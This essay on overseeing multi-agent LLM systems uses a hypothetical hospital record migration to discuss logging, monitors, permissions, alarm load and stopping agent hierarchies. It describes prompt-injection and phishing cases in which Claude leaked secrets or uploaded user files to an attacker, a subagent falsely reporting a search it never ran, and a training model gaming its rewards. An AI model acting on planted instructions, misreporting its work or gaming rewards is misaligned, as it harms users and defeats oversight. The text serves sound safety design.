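Software can record whether a message arrived without judging what it means. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds such records to an existing team of agents. It logs when a message is sent and when it is received as separate events, each with the sender, the recipient and an identifier. If the hospital's orchestrator sent a stop order to eight workers and the log contained six receipts, the operator would know which two had not received it.

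Checking messages takes time, and a small delay can grow. The same researchers paused one handoff between agents for one second. In a simple team of two agents, this lengthened the whole run by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, the average increase was 59 seconds but the median was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must account for most of the average. ChatDev's conversations also differ from one run to the next, so the pause may not have caused all of the extra time.

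The hospital can work with slower messages, but a team of robots in a burning building might not be able to. A designer could reduce the delay by checking ordinary reports after delivery and holding back only those that would lead to an irreversible action.

Checks on messages also have to cover shared files. Martin's agents used their database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Every database request went through the gateway, so operators could inspect them all in one place. At the hospital, a filter on the official message channel would miss any notes that workers left in the patient database.

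### Finding the fault in the logs

Logs are useful in an emergency only if someone can find the problem in them quickly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models do this. They ran five applications, each with three to five agents, and injected ten types of fault, from obvious ones such as a tool that returned an error to subtle ones such as a task sent to the wrong agent. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, contains 250 logs of faulty runs and 25 of normal ones.

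The models had to identify the type of fault and where it occurred. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the type correctly 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among ten types. Smaller models scored between 13.6 and 19.2 percent. The best result for location was 31 percent, and no model got both right more than 22 percent of the time. None was trained for the task, so a specialized or stronger model might do considerably better.

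The models had the most trouble detecting a bypassed guardrail, where a check that should have blocked a request let it through and the log recorded a pass. The hospital's overwritten allergy is similar, since the log records a successful copy. Giving the models a normal run of the same task for comparison raised their detection of another fault, an oversized tool response, by up to 55 percentage points, but did not solve the guardrail problem.

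Some of the difficulty may come from how the researchers shortened the logs. In their example, they cut an entry of 13,802 characters to a single line of 245. Without such compression, a log of a hundred entries may be too long for a small model to read, but the compressed line can leave out the text that would reveal a corrupted result.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) studied agents' own mistakes rather than injected faults. On its benchmark, Who&When, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step where the run went wrong was right 14.2 percent of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with AgentChaosBench's because the faults, logs and questions differ.

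Attribution is therefore too unreliable to be a condition for stopping, and it can wait until someone has to decide whether it is safe to restart. On Friday night, the staff need to know which patient records the workers have replaced, and the database's change history can list those even if no one knows which agent made the decisive mistake.

### Watching the orchestrator

Supporters of focusing oversight on the orchestrator also have a strong case. The orchestrator writes all the briefs and receives all the reports, so an overseer can cover the whole plan by watching that one agent, which takes far less work than reading every worker's log. Zhu and colleagues traced most failures to the orchestrator, and contradictions between briefs are easiest to find there.

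A monitor that only reads the orchestrator's messages on Friday night would see eight reports of successful copying. A better monitor could examine the plan before the migration starts, list the assumptions that must stay true, such as "only the eight workers write to the new database", and then check each one against the live system every few minutes. A simple query would find the nurses' entries even if no worker had reported them. Like SyncPlan's detector, this monitor could check only the assumptions someone thought to list.

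Orchestrators may also trust their subagents too much. Anthropic points out that using subagents to read untrusted material can protect the orchestrator, because they return selected facts instead of the raw text. But if the orchestrator gives a subagent's report more weight than ordinary tool output, it can also give more weight to hostile instructions repeated from that material. The same could happen with an honest mistake. For example, the orchestrator could take "No live entries found" as the result of a search when the subagent had never looked.

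The instructions an orchestrator receives during a job also affect whether it stops. In the run Martin describes, the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going. Such encouragement makes sense for a long proof, where giving up early wastes the work. At the hospital, the same reminders would push the orchestrator to finish the migration. The software could just as easily remind it to check whether anything has changed since the plan was written.

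### Limiting what the tools can do

Unlike the other places where oversight can attach, permissions can prevent harm before any agent or person understands what is happening. In an Anthropic phishing exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to send secret login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have stopped the leak.

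Its desktop product, Claude Cowork, can open a folder in one of three modes: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third mode would not protect the hospital if the database treated an overwrite as an ordinary edit. The workers would need a stricter version of the database rule proposed earlier, one that let them add rows but not change existing ones. Any attempt to overwrite the allergy entry would then fail with a visible error.

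The drawback is that the workers could no longer correct their own mistakes. They could instead ask the orchestrator to approve each correction, or write to a separate copy of the database that staff later merge into the real one. The separate copy is safer, but it leaves the hard decisions for later, when somebody has to settle every conflict between an old record and a new one.

Designers can also permit more than they intend. Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. In an outside party's demonstration, a file on the user's computer contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's account, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to that account through the approved address. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission for everything an agent can do there. Permission to write to the new database is just as broad,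 because it allows an agent to replace a nurse's entry as well as fill an empty row.

Isolation can also limit the spread of ordinary faults. When Martin's team put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out. In the runs with 1,000 agents, each agent had its own small virtual machine, so one agent could not use up another's resources.

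But strict isolation can prevent security staff from seeing what an agent is doing. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that the virtual machine around the agent blocked their own monitoring software. Administrators can export event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A hospital that isolates its worker agents should therefore send a copy of their actions in real time to a monitor outside the isolated environment.

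### What a person can keep up with

The simplest form of human oversight is for the agent to ask permission before each risky action. Claude Code began this way, and users approved about 93 percent of the requests. The rate may have been high because most requests were harmless, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks. Putting the agent in a sandbox, where it could act freely within limits, reduced the requests by 84 percent.

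Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from reviewing each action to intervening when something looks wrong. Anthropic expects this to be much less effective with several agents, since a person has to notice a problem before interrupting.

Alarms have the same problem as permission requests. Suppose N agents each take a actions per minute, a monitor wrongly flags a share f of them, and a person needs m minutes to dismiss each false alarm. One person can keep up only if:

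N × a × f × m ≤ 1

If each agent takes one action a minute, the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, and each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, one person can cover 200 agents. Martin's thousand agents would need five people, who would deal with about 1,700 false alarms in 28.7 hours. False alarms from the hospital's eight workers would take up 4 percent of one person's time.

An emergency can overload the people who review alarms, just as it can overload a manager whose subordinates suddenly pass up more problems. Once nurses are using the new database, many ordinary copies may look suspicious. If the monitor flags one action in ten, the eight workers will generate an alarm every 75 seconds, enough to occupy four people. Grouping alarms by the assumption they contradict would help, because one person could then deal with a single alert that someone else is writing to the database.

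Reviewers under pressure can also dismiss real alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It had been creating new environments faster than it could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Even an attentive person needs time to respond. Suppose the hospital's workers copy 1,000 records a minute, and one in 5,000 overwrites a nurse's entry. If the administrator needs 20 minutes to see the alert, log in and understand it, the workers will erase about four more entries. If the software pauses the workers when it sends the alert, those 20 minutes only delay the migration. Anthropic has observed that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An automatic pause makes human speed acceptable when the work can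 wait, but not when stopping is itself dangerous, as with a robot holding up a collapsing wall.

### Someone outside the chain of command

The strongest argument for oversight from outside the chain of command is that an outside person or agent can judge whether the finished result is safe to use, and can find harm that arises only when the parts are combined. A reviewer inside the chain usually sees one part of the work or a summary, and may depend on the orchestrator for both. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had some of an outsider's independence, although it was also one of the coders.

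At the hospital, an emergency department nurse may be the best outside observer. A nurse who entered an allergy at 9:00 and cannot find it at 9:10 knows that something is wrong, without needing to understand orchestrators or subagents. If the ward has a phone number for the migration team, or a button that pauses the migration, the nurse can raise the alarm without relying on the pharmacy worker, its summary or the orchestrator. A false alarm would cause a short delay.

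By judging results, the nurse can notice harm only after it has happened, and only in a record that somebody opens. Even then, a doctor who has never met the patient would not know that an allergy was missing from the record. The ninth worker proposed earlier would cover more records by sampling rows from every department, but it might miss a danger that any nurse would recognize.

Workers' logs and the live database are the best places to notice the problem, the orchestrator is the best place to examine the plan, and the people on the wards are the best judges of harm. If the hospital could have only one safeguard, it should choose a database permission that allows adding rows but not changing existing ones, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. The permission would not help in a different emergency, such as workers slowing the database until doctors could not open it.

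### How to stop a tree of agents

Stopping one agent is simple, because its operator can end the program. A hierarchy may contain agents that the operator does not know about, since some subagents can start subagents of their own. Suppose each of the hospital's eight workers has started four helpers, which makes 40 agents below the orchestrator. If a stop order passes down the hierarchy and each delivery succeeds 99 percent of the time, the order reaches all 40 agents only 67 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). If it doesn't reach a worker, it doesn't reach that worker's four helpers either.

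All the hospital's agents need access to the new database, so an operator can immediately stop them from writing there by revoking that access. This is safer than a stop signal that depends on messages. Claude Cowork already gives each session a limited access token, which an operator can revoke without affecting the user's own login. The hospital would need the same separation, because if the agents and nurses shared one database account, stopping the migration this way would also lock the nurses out.

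The agents should still be able to communicate after losing that access. In an early version of Cowork, the agent ran inside its virtual machine, and a failure there left it unable to respond. Anthropic moved the agent outside but kept code execution inside, so the agent could still talk to the user and help find the fault. Similarly, the pharmacy worker should still be able to explain what it saw after it loses write access.

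A full stop at the hospital would go through these steps:

1. **Withdraw write access** from every agent through the database itself.
2. **Deal with unfinished batches.** If the database handles each batch as a transaction, it either completes all the changes or makes none, so no patient is left with half a record.
3. **Turn off automatic recovery.** Otherwise, software that restarts failed subagents may treat the stop as a fault and launch replacements.
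4. **Confirm that the writing has stopped** by checking the database's change history, not the workers' replies.
5. **Save the logs and tell the staff** which records may be wrong.

Some actions need limits before the emergency begins, because stopping the workers later cannot undo them. The workers should never have permission to delete the old database, erase backups or send corrected prescriptions to a pharmacy while the migration is running. If the old records and the change history survive, most of the damage can be repaired, but a dose that a doctor has already given cannot be taken back.

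The system also needs a safe state to return to. When Anthropic saw signs in February that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, it went back to a saved version from before the model had learned the behavior, losing three days of training. The hospital can't simply do the same, because a copy of the database from before the migration lacks everything the nurses have entered since. In its safe state, both databases are intact, no agent can write to either, and staff use paper or the new system for current patients.

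Some systems can never stop without risk. A drone that loses all its instructions may fall, and a hospital pump that stops may leave a patient without a drug. Their designers have to prepare a fallback, such as landing or continuing at the last approved dose, and test that it works without the orchestrator.

### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people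 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements suit the hospital well, but the Act may not apply to its migration. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which would cover a program like the one in the sepsis experiment much more clearly than software that copies records. Yet the danger on Friday night comes from an administrative job that looks low-risk. Article 14 also does not specify how a stop should reach dozens of agents in several layers, so a provider would have to work that out.

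The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Singapore has addressed agents more directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance published in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit in advance what agents can reach and do, to make particular people accountable for them, and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. At the hospital, that checkpoint would have worked only if somebody had classified replacing a row as irreversible, and there would have been no reason to do that for an empty database.
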